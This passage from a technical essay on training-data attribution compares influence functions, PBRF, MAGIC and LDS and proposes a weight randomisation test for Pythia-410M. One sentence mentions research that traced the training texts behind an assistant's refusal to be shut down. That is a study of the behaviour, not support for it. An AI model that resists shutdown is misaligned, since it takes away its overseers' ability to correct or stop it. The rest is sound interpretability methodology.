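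How much this explains the real results depends on the number of classes. If two rankings put the same examples first, a fraction $f$ of the total, but order the examples independently within that group and within the rest, their expected rank correlation is $3f(1-f)$. In a large text corpus where one text in 1,000 is of the right kind for a query, complete agreement about which texts those are would produce a rank correlation of only 0.003. With four classes of equal size, it would be 0.56.

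Agreement about classes can't be the whole explanation. For AG News, which has four classes, Hanawa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between their two influence-function rankings. The correlation may be low because the query's label changed between the rankings. It may also reflect noise, since each ranking came from a single untrained network, whereas the best results in the retraining experiments came from averaging many. If label agreement made the untrained scores useful for the cats and dogs, trained and untrained rankings should have a correlation well above zero as long as the query keeps its label.

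Broad agreement of this kind may also have made small models look like better substitutes than they are. Khaddaj and colleagues compared narrow and wide classifiers on four CIFAR-10 test images across many altered training sets and found $R^2$ values of 0.97 to 0.99. Some of those training sets lacked 25%, 50% or 75% of the images in the test image's class. Removing most of a class should lower almost any classifier's confidence, so such cases can produce high agreement even if the models respond differently to individual images.

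### Separating class agreement from learning

The most direct check is to retrain only on subsets that all have the same class counts and calculate the LDS over those. In the invented example, the untrained model's LDS becomes -1 when the comparison is restricted to subsets with one cat and four dogs, because its predictions rank those subsets in exactly the reverse order. Researchers could also compute the rank correlation between the trained and untrained models' scores using only training examples that share the query's class.

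A check that takes less compute is to compare TRAK scores from the untrained network with a score that uses no network, such as 1 for a training example with the query's label and 0 for any other. If the TRAK scores have no higher LDS than this label score, the random network adds nothing beyond the labels. Multiplying the label score by the similarity of the raw images gives a second baseline, which would show whether the random network adds anything beyond labels and image similarity.

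Researchers could also try to remove the untrained component from the trained scores by fitting the trained scores as a multiple of the averaged untrained scores plus a constant, then keeping the residuals. Simple subtraction would not work because training changes the scale of the scores. In the invented example, predictions from the residuals would have a correlation of 0.30 with the retrained outputs, compared with 1 for the full trained scores. If the residuals predicted nothing, the trained scores would be no more informative than the untrained ones, as far as retraining can show.

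The identical subclass test offers a further check without retraining, because the labels no longer reveal the answer. With trained models, the gradient cosine beat the cosine of the raw inputs by 13 percentage points on this test. Running it on untrained networks would show how much of that advantage comes from training.

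## One trained model or the average over training runs

Researchers use influence scores to investigate why a particular trained model gave an odd answer. When choosing training data, they use the scores to estimate how the data would change a typical model trained in the same way.

Several researchers have measured instability in influence estimates between seeds. This instability could be a fault or a correct result, depending on whether a method is meant to explain one trained model or the average over training runs. Suppose a training passage strongly affects a query in one run and barely affects it in another with a different seed. A method that explains one checkpoint should report that difference, so its scores have to depend on that checkpoint's weights. A method that predicts the behaviour of a typical model should average the difference out as noise.

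When Grosse and colleagues looked for the texts behind an assistant's refusal to be shut down, they were asking about one model.

### The response around the final weights

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, make the best-known case for interpreting influence functions as describing one checkpoint. To explain why the estimates often bear little relation to the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, they split the discrepancy into five parts.

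| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from the original random weights, while the influence function describes changes from the final weights |
| Proximity gap | The damping constant holds the weights near their final values |
| Non-convergence gap | Training stopped early, so further training changes the model even if the data stay the same |
| Linearisation error | The influence function is a straight-line approximation |
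| Solver error | The software only approximates the inverse Hessian |

The three gaps arise because retraining and influence functions measure different things. Only the last two parts are errors in the estimate. On tasks ranging from small regressions to a two-layer language model, the gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. For the language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that influence functions do answer, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the final weights $\hat\theta$, it gives the new weights that minimise

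$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\hat\theta,x_i)\big)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. It measures each change with a Bregman divergence, which is zero when the prediction stays the same and, for squared error, grows with the square of the change. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the example $z$, and the last term penalises moving the weights far from where they were. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ corresponds to removing $z$.

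A model with one weight shows why the first term matters. Suppose the model outputs that weight as its prediction for all 100 training examples. The targets average 3, but training stopped when the weight was 1. If we remove an example with a target of 5 and train to convergence with squared error, the weight rises to 2.98 because of the extra training. With $\lambda = 0$, the PBRF instead lowers the weight from 1 to 0.96, as we'd expect from removing a high target.

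To test this account, Bae and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, deleted 20 random training images one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original weights | Retraining from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
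| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | -0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | -0.07 | -0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | -0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations over 20 images are rough, but the estimates agreed best with the PBRF for every network. Grosse and colleagues adopted the PBRF interpretation for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise treats the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation of retraining.

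The PBRF may not fully explain why a model behaves as it does, though, because it describes what would happen if someone pushed the finished model away from an example, not what would have happened if the model had never trained on it. An early example might have steered training towards one of several possible solutions, and a response that stays near the final weights can't show that. We could even compute the PBRF for a text that wasn't in the training data and so couldn't have shaped the model.

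The PBRF is also defined for random weights, where it describes how an untrained network would respond if its loss on one example were pushed up or down while it kept its meaningless predictions on the others. Influence functions may approximate this response well too, since Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error shrinks as networks get wider. An influence function can therefore estimate the PBRF accurately without depending on what the model learned. The weight randomisation test adds a check on whether training changed the responses.

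### Further training and nearby weights

People who didn't train a model often have only its final version, without the training code or earlier checkpoints. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* argues that attribution should then measure how sensitive the model is to each training example. As a gold standard, it proposes training the final model a little further and measuring how much each example affects the result. Further training changes a model even when the data stay the same, so the measurement has to be adjusted for that change. It also has to be averaged over several runs, because random choices in training add noise.

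Every run starts from the same final weights, so the average still reflects the peculiarities of that checkpoint and doesn't describe a typical model. Averaging removes only the randomness of the measurement.

The researchers show that the main gradient-based methods all approximate further training in different ways, and they measured how accurately the methods do so on tables, images and text. First-order methods, which use gradients without a curvature correction, were sometimes very accurate, but their accuracy fell as the further training went on. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate. So influence functions aren't clearly better than gradient similarity even at approximating further training, the question that suits them best.

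Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, examine the surroundings of a checkpoint by sampling. They draw many slightly different sets of weights near the final ones and record the loss on every training example and query each time. If the losses on a training text and a query rise and fall together, the text gets a high score. With the sign set so that supportive examples are positive, the score is

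$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(z_q,\theta)\big), \qquad p(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

The distribution favours weights that fit the training data and lie close to the checkpoint, and $\gamma$ determines how close. Sampling works like noisy training. Each step follows the gradient of a batch, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. Sampling does not require the Hessian, so it avoids EK-FAC's assumptions about the structure of the curvature. Kreer and colleagues prove that the leading term of the score is a damped influence function, and the remaining terms reflect the shape of the losses further from the checkpoint.

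In the language model Pythia-2.8B, the method found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". Shared tokens explain these pairs less easily than they explain a list of texts that repeat the query's wording, but the pairs are selected examples.

Sampling from this kind of distribution is difficult in deep networks, and the results may be biased. There is also no rigorous way to choose $\gamma$ or the amount of noise, though both affect what the score means.

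A weight randomisation test would need care here because the sampling steps follow the training gradients. A network that started with random weights would begin to learn during sampling unless $\gamma$ were large enough to keep it near those weights. The scores meant to represent an untrained model would then come from a partly trained one.

Kreer and colleagues report that their scores predict the results of retraining experiments, often better than strong influence-function baselines. But their method describes one checkpoint, while retraining experiments measure how newly trained models behave, so accurate predictions are evidence about typical models.

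### A distribution over training runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence estimates should target the distribution of models. They treat each trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset, so removing an example shifts that distribution. To predict the shift, they train several models with different seeds, compute an influence estimate for each one at the end of its run, and adjust its weights by that estimate. The adjusted models approximate a sample of models retrained without the example.

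Their justification starts from unrolled differentiation, which tracks how sensitive the weights are to one example throughout training. In a simplified version with one weight, let $r$ be this sensitivity, $h$ the curvature of the average loss, $g$ the example's gradient and $\eta$ the step size. Each training step updates the sensitivity as follows:

$$r \;\leftarrow\; (1-\eta h)\,r + \eta\, g.$$

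At each step, the example adds $\eta g$ to $r$, and the curvature removes a fraction $\eta h$ of the value $r$ already had. If $h$ and $g$ stay constant, $r$ settles at $g/h$, which is the influence function. With $h = 2$, $g = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, $r$ starts at zero, reaches about 0.45 after ten steps and approaches 0.5.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version that allows the loss to have more than one minimum. It requires training to run indefinitely with shrinking steps and settle quickly enough at a local minimum. The curvature at that minimum can be zero in some directions, called flat directions, but the nonzero curvatures can't be arbitrarily small. The example also mustn't push the weights along the flat directions, because nothing would erase those pushes and $r$ would keep growing. Even under these conditions, the sensitivity can have a component along the flat directions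 that depends on the history of the run, and influence functions leave it out.

A second proof replaces the training process with a probability distribution over the final weights, in which weights with lower loss are exponentially more likely. As the distribution concentrates on the best-fitting models, influence functions give the best small shift from the original distribution to the distribution with one training example removed. The proof assumes all the best-fitting models have the same loss on the removed example.

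The experiments used small networks. One predicted the strength of concrete from eight measurements. Late in its training, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation had a correlation of about 0.9. The part along the flat directions contributed very little.

They also suggest that noise in the retraining results could explain the poor match with leave-one-out retraining. On the concrete data, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the original and retrained models used independent seeds. The predictions came from unrolled differentiation, so the result shows that single examples have a predictable average effect but doesn't directly test influence functions.

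Measuring how removing an example changes the average output takes hundreds of training runs because outputs vary between seeds. Suppose removing an example shifts the average output by 0.01, while outputs from different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 200 runs on each version of the dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.01, as large as the effect.

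Removing data can also change how much the outputs vary between runs without changing their average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 different random tenths of the training data and trained 50 models on each remaining set. The removals that most changed the average overlapped with those that most changed the variance by only 8% for the concrete network and 11% for a digit classifier, about what we'd expect by chance. Only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance reasonably well.

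This is a good argument for averaging, but it doesn't justify using random weights. Each influence estimate in the argument comes from the end of a training run, and an untrained network isn't a sample from the distribution of trained models. The theory also has little bearing on large language models, whose developers usually stop training well before convergence.

### Why LDS can reward scores that ignore the checkpoint

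Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any attribution method into two parts. Let $f(S)$ be the output of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the data, which varies with the seed, and let $\hat f(S)$ be the method's prediction. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(S)-f(S))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(S)-\mathbb{E}[f(S)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(S)].$$

If the retrained models use new seeds, no method can reduce the variance that the seeds cause, so the best possible prediction is the average output over seeds. That average does not depend on which checkpoint we started with, so anything in a score that is peculiar to one checkpoint can only make the prediction worse.

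The LDS works the same way, because it compares predictions with the outputs of newly trained models. Suppose the effect of removing data from a run has two independent, equally large parts, one shared by all runs and one specific to that run. One set of scores captures both parts perfectly for a particular checkpoint, while another captures only the shared part and is identical for every checkpoint. The table gives their ordinary correlations with the two kinds of outcome.

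| Scores | Outputs averaged over many new seeds | Outputs from repeating the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.71 | 1 |
| Shared part only | 1 | 0.71 |

If the researchers trained only one new model per subset, the correlations with the new seeds would fall to 0.5 and 0.71, and the scores that ignore the checkpoint would still have the higher correlation. This is one way scores from random weights can predict retraining, as they did in some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

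Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend replacing the LDS with a version that compares distributions of outputs using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This version would detect changes in variance that the LDS misses. Influence scores that ignore the checkpoint would still do well on it because, like the LDS, it describes the distribution over all runs.

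### Repeating one run with less data

A fairer test for claims about one model repeats its training run with the same initial weights and data order, and changes only which examples the run includes. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. Since the seed no longer adds variation, a perfect method could predict every outcome.

MAGIC gives each training example a weight of 1 and differentiates the final output with respect to those weights, through every step of training. This derivative is called a metagradient. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, MAGIC adds up the metagradient's entries for those examples and subtracts the total from the original output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one metagradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset, and that computing it takes about as much compute as the training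 run.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and repeated the run. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance. The method requires a smooth training process, in which a small change to an example's weight has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but researchers can often build smooth versions of them.

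The usual weight randomisation test doesn't apply to MAGIC, whose scores depend on training by construction. If a network has taken no training steps, changing how much an example counts in training has no effect, so every score is zero and the examples can't be ranked. The accuracy of MAGIC's scores doesn't carry over to influence functions, which use the final weights and can produce a full ranking from a network that was never trained.

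Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared several methods on three pretrained language models. They trained each model for 16 more updates on 512 short passages from Wikipedia. They then repeated this training 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and those changes. A dash means the method needed more hardware than was available.

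| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer in each sample | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer in each sample | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
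| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

AdamW-influence tracks the effect of each example through the later updates of AdamW, the optimiser used in training. Its reduced versions keep a random sample of each layer's gradient and average the scores from ten such samples. SOURCE approximates the same process by dividing training into segments. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the final checkpoint.

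For GPT-2, the methods that followed the full training run were the most accurate, but they were slow. MAGIC took 1,265 seconds to score the 64 queries, compared with 17 seconds for full EK-FAC. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE did worse than EK-FAC, so following the run doesn't always give a better result.

EK-FAC's correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 show that scores from a final checkpoint can predict what happens when a run is repeated without one passage. This is better evidence about individual models than an LDS would be. But the runs started from pretrained weights and were very short, so the experiment doesn't test whether EK-FAC can trace what a model learned during pretraining.

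The comparison also has no scores from a GPT-2 with random weights. If such scores predicted the same 50 results nearly as well, the correlations would mostly reflect resemblance between passages. Scores from GPT-2 before the 16 updates would also help, because they would show whether the run itself made the scores more accurate.

### What a randomisation result means for each question

A high correlation between the trained and untrained rankings is a serious problem for a claim about one checkpoint, because the ranking then can't show what that model learned. A low correlation removes that objection, but the checkpoint's ranking could still be wrong. Researchers could check it by repeating the run without the top-ranked examples or, if they have only the final model, by training it further.

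A claim about typical models calls for comparing scores averaged over many trained models with scores averaged over many untrained ones. The result can be very different from a comparison of two single models. Suppose scores from any two trained models have a correlation of 0.1, as do scores from any two untrained models, and the noise-free averages of the two groups have a correlation of 0.9. Scores from one trained and one untrained model would then have a correlation of only about 0.09, and would seem to depend strongly on the learned weights. With 50 models in each group, the correlation between the averages would be about 0.76.

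The data and the architecture might largely determine which examples matter to a typical model, so the scores could be correct even if the averages are highly correlated. The scores could still be useful for choosing data, but not as evidence of the concepts these models learn.

If the averages over trained models and over untrained models are each reproducible but have a low correlation with each other, training has changed the ranking in a way that doesn't depend on the seed. This is stronger evidence of dependence on learning than a low correlation between one trained model and one untrained model, but it requires many training runs. Researchers usually have only one training run of a large language model. They can test whether that model's scores differ from those of untrained copies, but they can't tell how much of the difference another pretraining run would reproduce.

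## Designing the test for large language models

A limited arXiv search found no published weight randomisation test of influence functions on a language model that generates text. One may exist in a paper's appendix or in the documentation of an attribution library such as Bergson or dattri, which the search didn't cover. The closest published results are Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test on the last layer of BERT and Zhang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning.

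Running the test on a large model is not technically hard, because the software that scores a trained model can also score a copy with random weights. But several design choices can determine the result.

### Which weights to replace

Each choice of comparison model tests for a different kind of dependence.

| Comparison model | What a high correlation with the trained model's ranking suggests |
|---|---|
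| Same architecture, newly drawn random weights | Most of the ranking existed before training |
| The run's own step-0 checkpoint, saved before the first update | The same, or the run kept traces of its particular starting weights |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | The sizes of the weights matter more than their arrangement |
| Trained model with one group of layers randomised | The ranking depends little on what that group learned |
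| An early checkpoint | The ranking needs only what the model learns early on |
| The base model before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning changed the ranking little |

New random weights should follow the initialization recipe the model's developers used, because developers often start some layers with smaller weights than others, and a software library's default settings may ignore this. A step-0 checkpoint avoids the problem. It also lets researchers compare the trained model's influence rankings with those from its own starting weights and from the starting weights of other runs. If the correlation is clearly higher with its own starting weights, some of the ranking comes from that run's random starting point.

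Shuffling keeps every matrix's overall size and its unusually large entries, which newly drawn weights lack. But a shuffled model can be confidently wrong. If the scores it gives possible next tokens, before they are converted to probabilities, have a standard deviation of 3 and are unrelated to the right answer, its average loss will be about 4.5 higher than if it gave every token the same probability. Its error signals will then point away from whichever tokens it happens to favour, and this alone could change the ranking.

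Randomising one group of layers at a time shows which layers the influence estimates depend on. Vitel and Chhabra divided their models into word embeddings, four groups of attention layers and a classification head, and a similar division would work here. But a high correlation is hard to interpret in this version of the test, because the other layers keep their trained weights.

The test needs to randomise the embedding table and the output layer too, even if the scores leave them out, as they do in Liu and colleagues' speed tests on large models. A trained embedding table places related words near each other, and that similarity affects every layer above. A useful extra comparison would keep the trained embedding table and randomise everything else, to show how much of the ranking comes from learned word similarity.

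An early checkpoint is a stricter baseline than random weights. Language models generally learn how common each token is before they learn much else, so a model a few hundred steps into training can show how much of the ranking depends on token frequency.

The base model is the right comparison for claims about fine-tuning, such as where an assistant learned to refuse a request. A high correlation wouldn't mean that the scores are independent of the learned weights, because the base model has already learned a great deal.

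### A random-weight control with a mixed result

Random weights often change a measure only partly. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) gives an example from outside training-data attribution. The paper studies models that convert an image into vectors and pass these to a language model with a question. Researchers often measure how similar the image and text vectors become inside the language model, and treat high similarity as a sign that the model has combined the two. When Wang and colleagues replaced the image vectors with random noise, accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points across 13 models, but the similarity stayed high.

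They then checked whether the architecture alone could explain this. One of their measures is the highest cosine between any combination of the 30 main directions of variation among the image vectors and any combination of the 30 main directions among the text vectors. They calculated this for four models with noise in place of the image, then redrew the weights at random and calculated it again.

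| Model | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 0.987 | 0.736 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 0.963 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.902 | 0.681 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.745 | 0.669 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the high similarity comes from the trained weights and is not a generic property of the architecture. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Two unrelated sets of 30 directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have a highest cosine of roughly

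$$2\sqrt{c(1-c)}, \qquad c = 30/d,$$

which is about 0.18 for the 3,584 dimensions of the 7B model. Training raised the measure from 0.669 to 0.745, so about 87% of the excess over chance was already there with random weights. For the 0.5B model, which has 896 dimensions, the figure is about 60%.

The same thing could happen with influence estimates, which is another reason to report the reference correlations. The control also shows why it is useful to repeat the random draw and describe it exactly. Wang and colleagues report only one value per model. They write in the text that they redrew the weights of both the language model and the component that converts the images, but in the table's caption they mention only the language model.

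The models with random weights answered 11.6% to 24.3% of the questions correctly when given the real images, close to the 20% expected from guessing. This confirmed that replacing the weights had erased what the models knew. The check is worth repeating for a language model, whose loss with random weights should be near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or about 10.8 for 50,304 tokens.

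### Keeping the query the same

In many studies of language models, the query is a prompt together with the model's own answer. An untrained model's answer would be a string of random tokens, so if each model generated its own answer, the two rankings would be for different texts. The correlation between the rankings would fall, and the method would pass the test even if its scores did not depend on the weights. Both models should score the same prompt and answer. If the test includes several trained models, the answer should have a high probability under all of them.

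A fixed text can still act as a different query for different models if the score combines several examples. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for training sentences that support a model's grammar. Each query was a set of sentence pairs, and each pair had one grammatical and one ungrammatical version of a sentence, such as one ending in "themselves" and one ending in "itself". For each pair, the margin $m$ is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The gradient of this loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$.

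That weight depends on what the model has learned. If a trained model has a margin of 6 on one pair and -1 on another, the weights are 0.002 and 0.73, so the second pair almost entirely determines the ranking. An untrained model has margins near zero and counts both pairs about equally. The two rankings could then differ simply because they reflect different sentences.

Pairs with different numbers of tokens cause a worse problem. An untrained model gives every token a log-probability of about -10.8, so one extra token shifts the margin between the two sentences by about 10.8 against the longer one. Dai and colleagues avoided this by using a vocabulary of whole words, but most language models split some words into pieces. Using only pairs with the same number of tokens, and attributing the margin instead of the loss, solves both problems.

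Paired sentences are otherwise a good choice for this test. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, which removes much of the effect of the words the pair shares. The words that differ still affect the score. For the pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the subtraction reduced BM25 to a search for "France".

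### Refitting the curvature

Influence functions need an estimate of curvature as well as gradients, and the untrained model needs its own. Reusing the trained model's estimate applies a correction for one set of weights to gradients from another. The directions this correction shrinks or stretches have no particular meaning in the random network, so it scrambles the untrained model's ranking and makes a low correlation with the trained model's ranking more likely. It also adds learned information to scores that are supposed to contain none.

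The estimate should use the same texts for both models. Some implementations calculate curvature from the actual next tokens, and others use tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. A well-trained model samples tokens at frequencies similar to those in real text, but an untrained model samples almost uniformly from the vocabulary, so "the" would appear about as often as a rare surname. Using the actual tokens for both models avoids this difference, though it gives a less principled estimate of the curvature.

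Damping also needs care, because the same constant can affect two models differently. If a layer's average curvature is 0.1 in one model and 0.001 in the other, a damping constant of 0.01 is a small adjustment in the first. In the second, it is ten times the curvature and nearly cancels the curvature correction, leaving something close to a plain gradient dot product. Liu and colleagues set damping to 0.1 times each layer's average curvature, which keeps its relative size the same in both models.

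TrackStar is also difficult to apply to an untrained model because it rescales gradients with statistics that the optimiser collects during training. Researchers could calculate equivalent statistics for the trained and untrained models by running the same texts through each one without updating the weights, or they could leave out the rescaling for both.

It is useful to also compute the gradient cosine, which uses no curvature. If the trained and untrained models' rankings agree under the cosine but disagree once each model has its own curvature correction, the difference comes from the correction and may be learned information or noise. Scoring each model twice, with curvature estimated from different samples of text, would help distinguish the two.

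### Normalising the gradients

In an untrained model, every token's error signal has a length of almost exactly 1, because the model gives the correct token a probability near zero. When a trained model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the length is between 0.10 and 0.14. Long texts therefore tend to have large gradients in an untrained model, while texts with many surprising tokens tend to have large gradients in a trained one. With plain dot products, this difference alone could change the rankings, even if the same texts resembled the query in both models.

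Dai and colleagues divide each score by the length of the training gradient, measured using the curvature. If $q$ is the query's gradient, $g$ the training text's and $B$ the approximate inverse Hessian, the score is

$$r = \frac{q^{\top} B\, g}{\sqrt{g^{\top} B\, g}}.$$

The query's gradient needs no such treatment when researchers rank texts for one query at a time, since its length multiplies every score equally.

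Normalising favours very short texts and removes some of what the model has learned about which examples still matter. Reporting the unnormalised scores as well would show how much normalising changed the results. If the two sets of results differ, ranking the texts by gradient length alone, without a query, would help explain why.

Even after normalisation, an untrained model's gradients may be hard to tell apart. Such a model can lower its loss fastest on almost any text by making common tokens more likely, so the gradients of unrelated texts share a large component. Their cosine similarities would then be close together, and small differences would determine the ranking. Subtracting the average training gradient from each text's gradient before scoring removes the shared component. This subtraction is best done as a separate analysis, because a curvature correction already shrinks that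 component.

### Choosing the candidate texts

Scoring a whole pretraining corpus usually takes too much compute. Sindlinger and colleagues drew a sample of five million sentences for each analysis. When they studied individual facts, they used the same sample for every fact and added the sentences that supported the one being studied. A purely random sample would probably miss most of those sentences.

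The mix of candidates largely determines what the rank correlation measures. In a random sample, nearly all the texts are unrelated to the query, so the correlation mostly measures how similarly two models order irrelevant texts. If every candidate comes from a keyword search, the correlation measures only how similarly the models order texts that share words with the query.

One possible way to handle this is to use control groups like those of Dai and colleagues. For each influential sentence, they drew a random sentence of the same length with a similar average word frequency. They also collected the sentences with the highest BM25 scores for the words in the queries. On average, the influential sentences had BM25 scores only 1.15 to 1.33 times those of the matched random group and about half those of the BM25 group. So shared words explain at most part of why the influential sentences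 were selected, though an untrained network could still favour the same sentences for reasons that BM25 doesn't capture.

Before scoring any passages in the weight randomisation test, researchers can match each passage that supports the answer with passages that have a similar BM25 score but don't support it, and cut every text to the same number of tokens. Comparing rankings within these matched groups shows whether the two models still agree when word overlap and length are roughly equal. Cutting a text can remove the relevant sentence, so the text that is kept should be centred on it.

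The BM25 settings also need checking. Search programs normally ignore very common words, but Sindlinger and colleagues kept them because some of their paired sentences differed only by a word such as "not". Decoys can also be matched too closely. If they share the names, the relation and the format of the supporting passages, some probably support the answer indirectly, and a model that has learned from them should rank them highly.

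### Models with several seeds

The Pythia language models suit this test because their training data and checkpoints are public. The original family had one training run per size. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends it to ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

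Some runs are unsuitable. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared the predictions of the 410-million-parameter models and found that seeds 3 and 4 differed much more from the others than the others did from each other. Both runs had sudden loss spikes during training, and including them would make trained models seem to agree less than they normally do. A few intermediate checkpoints from other seeds were also missing from the public release.

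In the standard PolyPythias runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. For the 160-million-parameter size, the release also includes data-seed models, which share the same initial weights and differ only in data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used both kinds of model to study how one model can pick up another's preferences from unrelated data.

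The data-seed models all start from the same initial weights, so treating them as fully independent runs would overestimate how well influence rankings reproduce across different initial weights. The trained–untrained correlation would look low by comparison, making the scores seem more dependent on learning than they are. Tang and colleagues used two other models when they needed different initial weights with the same data order.

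Researchers can also train their own models. Dai and colleagues trained five models of 67 million parameters that differ only in their initial weights. Each run took 13 to 27 hours on one H100 GPU, so a set of five takes roughly 115 GPU-hours.

### Computing costs

Liu and colleagues timed four attribution libraries on Pythia-410M, including their own dattri-LLM. Each library scored 1,024 passages of 512 tokens against 16 queries on one A40 GPU with 46 GB of memory. The table gives the time in seconds, with peak memory in brackets. A dash means the library doesn't support that combination.

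| Method | dattri-LLM | Bergson | Kronfluence | LogIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, compressed | 40 (13 GB) | 39 (8 GB) | – | 71 (7 GB) |
| Gradient dot product, full | 58 (31 GB) | 121 (30 GB) | 57 (28 GB) | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 59 (18 GB) | – | – | 146 (7 GB) |
| EK-FAC, full | 230 (38 GB) | 461 (44 GB) | 360 (28 GB) | Out of memory |

Scoring 100,000 passages with compressed EK-FAC in dattri-LLM would take about 1.6 hours for each set of weights, or 6.2 hours with the full version, if the time grows in proportion to the number of passages.

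The test is also feasible for much larger models. On four H200 GPUs, compressed EK-FAC in dattri-LLM processed 16.1 passages per second for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 5.6 for one with 110 billion. At those rates, 100,000 passages would take about 1.7 and 5 hours, respectively, though Liu and colleagues used only one query for the smaller model and four for the larger.

Checking influence estimates by retraining takes far more compute. Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models with different data removed, and their validation took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Adding ten more random initializations of a 110-billion-parameter model would take only the time to score them, because they need no training. The comparison with a second training run remains infeasible for large models.

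### A proposed protocol for Pythia-410M

The proposed protocol below tests whether normalised EK-FAC scores for factual queries depend on what Pythia-410M learned. Its sample sizes and cutoffs are judgement calls.

1. Take the final checkpoints of eight runs: the original and seeds 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Use the step-0 checkpoints of the same runs as the untrained models, and confirm that their loss is close to 10.8.
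2. Choose eight facts from each of 20 relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, giving 160 queries. BEAR, the benchmark that Sindlinger and colleagues used, words each fact in three ways. Keep only facts that all eight trained models get right in every wording. GPT-2-medium, which is of similar size, managed this for about 780 of the 7,731 facts, so there may be enough. Set aside four relations for checking the settings and use the other 16 for the results.
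3. For each fact, find ten passages in the training data that mention both of its entities and state the fact. Match each one with four passages that have similar BM25 scores but don't state it. Add 12,480 random passages for a shared pool of 20,480, with every passage cut to 128 tokens.
4. Score all the passages for each query with every model, using the same prompt and answer throughout. Use the attention and multilayer perceptron layers, refit the curvature for each model on the shared pool with the actual next tokens, and set damping to 0.1 times each layer's average curvature. Normalise with Dai and colleagues' formula. Turn off dropout and use 32-bit precision.
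5. Score each model a second time with a different random compression of the gradients. The compression must be the same for every text within one scoring, but should differ between models so that they don't share its noise.
6. Repeat the analysis with the gradient cosine and BM25. BM25 gives the same ranking for every model, so it confirms that the calculation can detect a complete failure.

With two scorings for each of the 16 models, the test needs 32 passes. Scaling up the timing for 16 queries and 1,024 passages gives about 3.3 hours per pass, or 105 hours in total on an A40. The actual time should be well below that, because the passages are a quarter as long and dattri-LLM can store the training gradients and reuse them for new queries.

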